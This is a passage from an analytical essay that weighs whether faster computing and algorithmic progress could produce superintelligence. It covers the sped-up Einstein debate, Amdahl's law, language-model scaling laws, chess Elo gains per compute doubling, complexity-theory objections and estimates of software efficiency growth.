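Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, called this an odd conclusion. It would be odd for a fast dog, but it is more plausible for a large group of fast, capable engineers, because human engineers are already trying to build better minds at ordinary speed. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, undermines the dog argument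 because a simulated person would start with human abilities. They also cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person, which would give it about 2,700 years of mental work in a day.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) imagines a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. If it started with the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In one year, it could do a thousand years of thinking at its peak. Aaronson adds sped-up versions of von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He expects this group would soon dominate intellectual life, although none of its members would be a deeper thinker than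 the original.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein" and that a faster version would simply offer his impractical political advice sooner. Ernest Davis, commenting on the debate, imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. Davis expected this scientist to produce thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. He agreed that a faster Einstein would have produced his famous work within about a week, but thought nobody could be confident about how much more would follow.

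*Einstein-Years* (2022), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, notes that Einstein spent decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as the blogger knows, made no useful progress. The blogger doubts that age was the cause. Einstein's background and interests suited the problems he solved early on, but later led him down a path that did not work. With a thousand more years, he might have stayed on it. One career is weak evidence, but it suggests that a million copies of one scientist could share the same blind spot.

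4gravitons nevertheless accepts Aaronson's broader point. Over the same century, other physicists developed the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles. A fast simulation of a scientific community, with new members who bring new interests, could therefore achieve much more than a fast simulation of one genius, but it would also be much harder to build.

### Searches that outgrow speed

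Pinker also argued that a thousandfold speed-up is almost worthless when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If specifying a scientific theory requires answers to 50 yes-or-no questions, there are 2^50 possible theories, or about a million billion. Each further question doubles the number, so ten more multiply it by 1,024. A computer that can check every 50-question theory in a year would need to be about a thousand times faster to check every 60-question theory in the same time.

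A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play needs 35 times more work to look one move further ahead, counting each player's move separately. Running it a thousand times faster lets it look not quite two moves further. A better algorithm makes extra speed more valuable because it can ignore lines that cannot affect its choice. At best, this reduces the growth from 35-fold to about sixfold per move, so the same speed-up lets the program look nearly four moves further.

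Walsh makes a broader version of this argument. Even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with an algorithm whose running time grows super-exponentially with the size of the problem. Some problems are also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however fast it runs, can give the right answer in every case. But Walsh acknowledges that much of AI relies on shortcuts that work in practice even when a problem is intractable in the worst case. Yampolskiy adds that a machine need not solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

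Aaronson thinks Pinker's argument misses the point of the Einstein example, because a simulated Einstein would already be as good as the real one at finding shortcuts through the possible theories before anyone sped him up. Pinker is right that speed adds little to a blind search, and Aaronson is right that it can help a lot when a mind already knows roughly where to look.

### Waiting for the world

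Thinking is only part of most projects. Pinker points out that scientists must also build particle accelerators, launch space probes and run clinical trials, so thinking a thousand times faster would not speed up science a thousandfold. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate the benefit of speeding up part of a task, can show how much this other work would limit the gain. The law derives from a 1967 argument by the computer architect Gene Amdahl about the limits of using many processors at once.

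Let p be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, and let k be the factor by which thinking speeds up. If the project originally takes one unit of time, the thinking now takes p/k and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

A ten-year project might involve nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, deliveries and other people. If thinking becomes a million times faster, the nine years shrink to less than five minutes but the year of waiting remains, so the project is about ten times faster. If thinking takes up 99 percent of the ten years, about five weeks of waiting remain, and the project is about a hundred times faster.

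| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 999 times |

If thinking takes 90 percent of the time and waiting takes the rest, the first thousandfold increase in thinking speed brings almost all the benefit. Another thousandfold increase makes the work only about 1 percent faster. At that point, halving the waiting time would help far more than any further increase in thinking speed.

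Amdahl's law assumes that the project still requires the same amount of waiting. A fast thinker could reduce the waiting by analysing old data more thoroughly, replacing some experiments with simulations, or choosing experiments more carefully. Mateus Araújo, another commenter on Aaronson's post, argues that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it. If so, a faster mind could have saved decades without new experiments. This probably overstates the possible saving, since later experiments helped physicists see which parts of the old theory were in trouble. But it does show that a field can have evidence whose implications nobody has worked out. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, so faster thinking could speed it up much more than medicine, where a five-year trial takes five years however quickly the researchers think.

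### Speed spent on learning

Walsh says that faster computers have let AI systems learn more quickly and from larger data sets, and will help people build artificial intelligence. But he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace the many years of experience and training on which human intelligence depends.

Faster thinking can improve some skills by fitting more practice into the same time. The Go program AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random moves, and played about 5 million games in training. At an hour per game, a person would need about 570 years of nonstop play to match that. Training changed the numbers inside the program's neural network but not its learning method. The program became a far better player, stronger than the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

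This worked because a computer can play both sides of a Go game and determine who has won. A system learning to treat patients cannot generate reliable experience so easily, and if it has to wait for patients to recover, Amdahl's law applies again.

A slower computer running the same training program would eventually have produced the same Go player. In that sense, speed only saves time, as it does for a program that does not learn. But learning that would take centuries on one machine might take days on another, so speed can determine which abilities exist at a given date. It cannot take a learner past the point where its training method stops producing improvement.

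Nobody knows where that point lies for machines in general. Walsh suggests that intelligence may have limits, set by physics or by regularities such as Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit or that it lies far beyond them. Chalmers would be extremely surprised if evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities for intelligence.

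Walsh also questions why the human level should be a threshold for runaway progress, since intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to people. Yampolskiy answers with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any calculation that a computer can. If so, extra time helps a person much more than it helps a dog, because the person can follow any written procedure. But inventing a good procedure is harder than following one, and Walsh's arguments about self-improvement and diminishing returns concern how well machines could invent one.

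The dog argument is therefore sound for a program that stays the same, but it does not rule out large gains from faster learning. A sceptic would also have to show that learning levels off before it produces such gains. Whether it does depends on how much ability each increase in compute adds.

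## How much ability extra computing buys

A computer can use extra operations to become more capable mainly through search, which means trying more possibilities before settling on an answer, and learning, which means adjusting a program with more examples or practice. Researchers who have measured the gains from each usually find that every equal step up in ability multiplies the compute required by the same factor, so steady progress needs exponential growth in compute.

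### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case for relying on computing power. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computing beat methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. He argued that when researchers build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, it helps at first, but the gains level off while computing keeps getting cheaper.

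In 1997, a chess program that relied on deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play had similar success at Go. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs that used statistical methods and much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

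These cases weaken the objection that making computers faster does not make them more intelligent, since nobody had to write an explanation of good chess into the program. But people still had to invent the search and learning methods, and Sutton does not estimate how much computing a given improvement requires.

### Scaling laws

Researchers have estimated how much language models improve with extra computing. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its error, or "loss", is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss follows a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute used in training. Some of these trends held over a range of more than ten million to one.

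Under a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor always cuts the error by the same percentage. Suppose the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the error by about 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, or just over a million times as much. Doubling the compute cuts the error by 3.4 percent, which fits the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that doubling a model's size or its data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

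The performance of leading AI supercomputers has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, compute would increase a millionfold in fifteen years. If budgets stopped growing and compute per dollar doubled every three years, the same increase would take sixty years.

The ability gained from extra compute also depends on how developers divide it between model size and training data. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, times the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, their formula makes the model 5.4 times larger and the data set only 1.9 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally,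 by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that used the same compute as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests, including a broad exam of academic knowledge, where it scored more than 7 points higher.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss L with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

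where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the terms. E is the loss of an ideal model, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term reflects the limited size of the model, and the third reflects its limited training. More compute can shrink the last two terms but never E. If E makes up more than half of the loss, no amount of compute can halve the total.

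These laws summarize experiments and are not laws of nature. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against treating the exponents as universal constants, because they vary with the model and the estimation method. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 result, reports later evidence that better data shifts the best balance towards larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. The formula also assumes that developers can find enough data to train the larger models.

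### Why a small fall in error can matter

Ten times the compute cuts a model's loss, its average prediction error over all tokens, by only 11 percent. That figure can understate the gain in ability, because most tokens are a poor test of what a model can do.

Suppose that a text of 1,000 tokens contains a single token that answers a hard question, and that more training raises the probability a model assigns to the right answer from 1 percent to 90 percent. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so the loss on this token falls by 4.5. The average loss over the whole text falls by 0.0045. If the average loss was 2, it has dropped by about 0.2 percent.

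Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If a job has 500 steps and each carries a 1 percent risk of a fatal mistake, the job succeeds 0.7 percent of the time. Halving the risk raises the success rate to 8 percent, and cutting it to 0.1 percent raises it to 61 percent.

Neither example proves that more compute will bring a particular ability. A developer can forecast a larger model's average loss fairly well without knowing which tokens it will predict better.

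### Compute for practice and for thinking

Developers now also use training compute for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits much of the recent progress in AI to this method. He suspects that performance may level off in fields where a program can't check the answers, so even unlimited compute might not make today's kind of AI system better than people at everything. Walsh has a more general doubt about whether speed can replace experience.

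Extra compute can also go into inference, which lets a trained model work longer on a question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens at the price of its Sol model. That is a small sum for results mathematicians had long sought, though it excludes the cost of training the model.

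Training models and running them use the same limited supply of chips. A company that expects heavy use may train a smaller model on far more data than the amount given by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes this approach, which makes training less efficient but saves compute each time someone uses the model.

### Seventy points per doubling in chess

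Chess offers the longest record of how extra computing power affects ability. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Equally rated players should each score 50 percent, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 73 points predicts a score of about 60 percent, and 400 points predicts about 91 percent.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 points per doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, had estimated a similar gain when planning its hardware, 200 points per tenfold increase. For Go, Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase.

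Programmers improved their software over the same decades, so a historical correlation may overstate the effect of hardware. Testing one program against itself avoids this problem. *Useful data*, a collection of results from the developers of the leading chess program Stockfish, includes a match in which one copy had eight times as much time as the other. The copy with more time was 218 points stronger, which is again 73 points per doubling. Using eight processors for the normal time added only 179 points, because the processors could not divide the search perfectly.

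The close agreement is partly luck, since the gain from each doubling depends on how much computing the program already does. In much faster games, the Stockfish developers' results imply about 130 points per doubling. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* implies a much smaller gain for large searches. It compares two versions of Stockfish, and the newer one needs to examine only a sixteenth as many positions to play as well as the older one. When both examine 64 million positions per move, the newer version is about 100 points stronger. The older version would have to double its search four times to close that gap, a gain of about 25 points per doubling.

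Ratings from Computer Chess Index (2026) show that extra thinking time helps less as chess programs improve. Stockfish 10, from 2018, gains 264 points between the shortest and longest games on the list, while Stockfish 18, from January 2026, gains 112. Stronger programs make fewer mistakes for extra thinking to correct, and more of their games end in draws.

Better software can make up for a lot of hardware. In the longer of two test settings, Stockfish 14 (July 2021) needs about sixteen times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17 (September 2024). At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months, the computing power a dollar buys would have grown only about fivefold in the same period.

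Thompson and colleagues found that progress outside games also requires exponential growth in compute. Ten times the compute improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree and raised the accuracy of predicted protein shapes by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that progress in such fields will become too expensive if compute stops getting cheaper, since each step would then cost ten times as much as the last. This holds if the mix of compute and ideas stays the same, but a better method can change how much a step costs, as later programs did for protein folding.

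### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Thompson and colleagues describe the gains in chess as linear because they measure them in Elo ratings, which, Ord points out, are logarithms of playing strength. In the underlying model, the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and adding 400 points to a player's rating multiplies those odds by ten. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, which is linear growth in rating but exponential growth in strength, since their odds against a fixed opponent were multiplied by about 1.24 every year.

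The choice of scale also affects how the return on compute looks. If ten times the compute adds 242 points, it multiplies the odds of winning by four. Strength measured by those odds then grows as compute to the power 0.6, an ordinary case of diminishing returns. The table applies this rate to larger increases in compute, alongside the language-model example with an exponent of −0.05. The last rows for chess are calculations rather than predictions, since the measured return shrinks at high levels.

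| Increase in compute | Prediction error left | Elo points gained | Odds of winning multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 97% | 73 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 89% | 242 | 4 |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 726 | 65 |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 1,452 | about 4,300 |

Ord gives another example from engineering. As a system's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, the improvements get smaller, but the average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the system became perfect, that number would become infinite, while the accuracy would only reach 100 percent. An infinity on a graph can therefore come from the choice of measure and need not mean unlimited intelligence.

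A quantity grows without limit by a fixed date exactly when its logarithm does, so taking logarithms cannot create or remove this kind of infinity. But it can turn exponential growth into linear growth, as Walsh noted, so anyone who claims that AI progress is exponential, or that returns are diminishing, needs a reason to prefer one scale. The odds of winning are usually the natural scale for a chess player, while degrees make more sense for a weather forecast, because people dress and plant crops according to the temperature.

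### The argument from computational complexity

Some critics argue that machines will be unable to solve hard problems on any reasonable scale. Computational complexity theory studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. In a blind search like Pinker's, where each added element doubles the computing time, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more elements in the same time.

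Walsh argues that even the shortcuts AI relies on have fundamental limits, and that for some classes of problems a superhuman machine could not find even a good approximate answer.

The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam applied the argument to the design of intelligence itself. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes and answers him in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. He concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor 70 percent as intelligent as itself. If the team has an ability of 1, the AI can handle a difficulty of 2, so it can design an intelligence equal to the square root of 2, or about 1.4. But by the same rule, the team could design only an intelligence of 1, so it could never have built the AI.

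Naam's later version avoids this flaw by assuming that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2. If difficulty still grows as the square, and every designer has the same compute, the levels are 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4 and so on, approaching 4. Naam takes this as evidence against runaway improvement. Gwern objects that the result depends on holding compute fixed, when an intelligent system could obtain more. In the same formula, doubling the compute for each new generation gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, without levelling off. Gwern also argues that a singularity does not require endless growth, only improvement to well above the human level. Both replies are sound, but the first does not show how fast anyone could supply the extra compute.

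Gwern's broader reply is that complexity theory usually describes how much computing it takes to find exact answers in the worst case, which real tasks rarely require. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, but researchers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. Sometimes engineers can change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot can always determine its position. Go is also extremely hard in the formal sense, but machines play it better than people.

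People face the same hard problems as machines, so complexity theory also does little to distinguish the two. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that, to surpass people, machines would only need better shortcuts than the imperfect ones evolution gave us. Even if both slow down steeply as problems grow, one may still be thousands of times faster than the other.

Finally, Gwern argues that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. With that gap, Komodo's expected score is 94 percent per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8 percent of the time. Similarly, an investor who beats the market by 1 percent every year can become very rich.

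This point is strongest for competition, where a narrow win can take the whole prize, and weaker for tasks such as weather forecasting, where a slightly better forecast is only slightly more useful. Gwern shows that complexity theory alone cannot rule out a singularity, but does not show that the shortcuts needed for one exist.

### Matrix multiplication

AI-generated proofs now show how much algorithms for multiplying matrices can improve on the obvious method, and where the improvement must stop. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their compute multiplying matrices. The obvious method, which students learn, takes about n^3 multiplications for two n-by-n matrices.

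In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. Dividing each matrix into four blocks turns the task into eight smaller matrix multiplications, and Strassen showed that seven are enough, with some extra additions. The same method can be applied to the blocks, and to the blocks within them. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, ten rounds reduce the number of multiplications from 8^10, about 1.07 billion, to 7^10, about 282 million. For n × n matrices, the number of operations grows as n^2.81 instead of n^3.

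Mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.37 over the following decades. Many expected it to eventually reach 2, the lowest conceivable value because the result has n^2 entries to write down. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. The proof did not include an explicit algorithm, but Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon provided one. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

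The table gives the cost for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best before OpenAI's results | 2.3712 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

In theory, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for this calculation by a factor of a thousand. Hardware speed would have to double ten times to match that, which would take about thirteen years at one doubling every sixteen months, or thirty years at one every three years. The speed-up from better algorithms also grows with the size of the problem, reaching more than thirty thousandfold for n = 1 million, while a faster chip gives the same speed-up at every size.

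In practice, the new method saves no computation. Pass calls it "galactic" because the constant factors that the table ignores are enormous. Its lower exponent outweighs them only when n is far larger than in any matrix that people use.

The lower limit, by contrast, applies to matrices of every size from 2-by-2 up. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports OpenAI's result that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, so by this bound no future method can reduce the ordinary method's count by more than a factor of 2,000. OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs, but the figure for each size rests on the written proof. That proof works by contradiction, showing that a faster method would let someone repeatedly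 compress a certain kind of network below the minimum size established by a separate proof.

The proven minimum compute for matrix multiplication applies only to exact products of arbitrary matrices. Engineers can use less compute by accepting approximate results, using matrices made mostly of zeros, or designing a network that needs fewer multiplications. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for the compute that a given level of intelligence requires.

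## Why hardware needs software, and where software comes from

Kurzweil and his critics agree that a fast computer is not intelligent without the right software, but they disagree about where that software would come from and how soon. Jaron Lanier doubted that programmers could make large programs work well. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves doubted that scientists would understand intelligence well enough by 2045 for anyone to program it.

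### Lanier's reverse Moore's law

In *One Half a Manifesto* (Edge, 2000), Lanier complained that software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster, which he called a "reverse Moore's Law". His example was indexing the files on his laptop so that he could search their contents. Around 1990 this took about an hour. Ten years later his laptop was far faster and had far more storage, but he had to leave the indexing running overnight.

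Lanier gave several reasons. The work a program must do often grows faster than the problem. If a program compares every file with every other file, 100 times as many files means 10,000 times as much work, so a processor 100 times faster still takes 100 times as long. Parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Lanier's hard disk had grown faster than the connection to it, which created a bottleneck. Large programs accumulate old code, and programmers must deal with many small incompatibilities between pieces written at different times. Finally, fast-improving hardware shortens deadlines, so programmers have little time to plan ahead.

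He thought the main problem was "brittleness", meaning that software breaks before it bends. He wrote that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". A single wrong character can stop an entire program.

Kurzweil replied, also on Edge, that Lanier had forgotten how limited old computers were, and invited him to try doing real work on one from fifteen years earlier. He blamed slow programs on users, who keep wanting more functions. He also pointed out that some complex software, such as the programs that land aircraft or monitor patients in critical care, very rarely fails.

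Kurzweil made the stronger case in this exchange. Lanier's new laptop probably had many more files to index, and Lanier admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved. But reliable landing software does a job that engineers can specify in advance, and nobody could write such a specification for intelligence. Kurzweil proposed to solve this problem by copying the brain's methods.

### The complexity brake

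Allen and Greaves criticized this plan in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. According to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they argued that creating the software for a singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They expected a "complexity brake" to delay that understanding, because studying a natural system more closely requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, which makes progress harder. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that researchers find more variation among the brain's neurons the closer they look.

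AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three possible routes to the software in the article, along with Allen's reasons for thinking that each was unlikely to succeed by 2045:

- Scientists could work out in detail how the brain produces thought. Allen thought this would require a massive acceleration in neuroscience, but discoveries come irregularly and the complexity brake slows them down.
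- Engineers could duplicate a brain. Even with a good scan, they would have to know how each part behaves, and Allen thought that knowledge was scant and not growing exponentially.
- Researchers could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought AI research was far from achieving this and was not improving exponentially, and he expected the complexity brake to apply here too.

The conclusion holds only if all three routes fail. AI Impacts also notes that Allen gave only qualitative evidence that progress was slow. Without measurements of how much work remains and how fast it is going, it is hard to tell whether slow progress will miss a particular date.

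### Kurzweil's reply to Allen

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) objected that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. He made two main arguments about software.

Kurzweil's first argument was that the brain's design is compact enough to reverse-engineer. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, but much of it is repetitive. He estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, and that about half of this concerns the brain. Many commercial programs are larger. The brain contains far more information than that, but he attributed the rest to repeated patterns of wiring and to learning.

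The small size of the genome is a good argument against the idea that someone must design trillions of connections separately. But a short description may still be hard to find or understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people spent centuries learning to play it well. A genome also works only inside a cell, so deriving a brain from one would require understanding a great deal of other biology.

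Kurzweil's second argument was that algorithms improve quickly. He cited an example that the US president's science advisers had published in 2010 and credited to Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin. The example concerns linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make from the materials it has. Grötschel said one production planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003.

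Eighty-two years is about 43 million minutes, so the solution came about 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. The problem would have taken about a month with only the new processors, and about 17 hours with only the new algorithms. Over the fifteen years, hardware speed doubled about every eighteen months and algorithm efficiency about every twelve.

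The example is real but unusually favourable to software. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar measurements. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made linear programming only 9 times faster, while better hardware made it 20 times faster. Algorithms made mixed-integer programming, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, 50 times faster. In another test, modern programs for solving logic problems, run on computers from around 1999, solved about as many problems as old programs run on modern computers. This suggests that hardware and software had contributed about equally. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that 30 to 43 percent had improved faster than hardware for problems of size one million, while many others had stagnated.

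Linear programming also differs from intelligence in that mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a correct answer. Grötschel's figures show that people can find much faster ways to solve a well-defined problem, but Allen and Greaves were worried about a problem that nobody could define that well.

### Software that nobody wrote line by line

Developers eventually got around the problem of defining intelligence by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. They based these networks on a general idea from biology, that simple connected units can learn by changing the strength of their connections, but they had no finished theory of the brain. These systems can hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems, including the recent results on matrix multiplication.

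This overturned Allen and Greaves's premise that broad machine abilities require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. The developers took the third route, building from scratch, and the complexity brake did not stop them because they could improve a network without understanding it. They could change the design or the data, retrain the network, and measure whether it did better. The brake may still slow neuroscience, and there is no full explanation of how the human mind works.

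Kurzweil's premise that the software would come largely from reverse-engineering the brain has also held up poorly. Researchers have not produced the whole-brain models he expected by now. He was more accurate about when capable software would arrive, and his point about compact designs is partly right. The code that trains a language model can be short, but the numbers the model learns may fill hundreds of gigabytes.

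Lanier's complaint that software is brittle still applies to ordinary programs, but less to trained networks. A language model can usually handle a misspelt or vague request because it works with probabilities instead of requiring an exact match, and in that respect it suits what Lanier calls a "universe that prefers statistics".

### Measuring better algorithms

Researchers measure software progress in AI by how much less training compute a newer method needs to match an older method's result. If it needs half as much, it is twice as efficient. A developer's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, which is the amount of compute the older method would need to match the developer's results.

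Ho and colleagues' 2024 study gives the standard historical estimate. They collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and studied pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They started with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for prediction error and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token of data more effective by a constant percentage every year. On this basis, they estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

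Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Actual compute grew about a millionfold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. But nobody observed the efficiency gain directly, and because new methods and larger computers tended to arrive together, their effects are hard to separate.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Their main approach implies that efficiency grows sixfold a year, doubling about every four and a half months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a lower figure, about 3.5-fold a year, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

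In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, says his best guess is tenfold a year. This includes post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model with methods such as reinforcement learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. Different ways of averaging its data give 16-fold or 60-fold a year, and its overall forecast for the following year is about 20-fold.

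| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | Range for yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | about 8 months | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 4.6 months | 2 to 50 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 3.6 months | 2 to 50 times |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20 times | 2.8 months | 2 to 200 times |

Epoch AI recalculated the range for the 2024 study with newer data, which made it wider than the original. All four ranges are so wide that the differences between the central estimates mean little. The estimates also rest on doubtful assumptions. For example, the 2024 study treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date. Ho acknowledges a criticism that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times lower.

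MIRI's figure is for "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an earlier model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute, but only because someone had already trained the larger model. Rapid catch-up progress therefore does not mean that the best models are improving equally fast.

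Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three sources that put the gain at about three- or fourfold a year, and argues that they measure different things. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third the cost of running one.

### Better data or better methods

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of the training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer data alone reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newer methods alone reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate reductions.

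Most of the data gain came from selecting web pages more carefully. That may help large models less, since they have room to learn from poorer text, and the supply of web pages is finite. The experiment may also understate the benefit of the newer methods. Patel and Han point out that many of them matter because they prevent training from breaking down in very large models, which a test on small models cannot measure.

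Data is also part of the answer to Allen and Greaves. Machines could learn much of what they must know about language and reasoning from text that people had already written, so scientists did not have to write all of it down for them.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold estimate. They removed modern features from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined, the features they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold if their separate gains had multiplied. Even with other researchers' estimates for inventions they did not test, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

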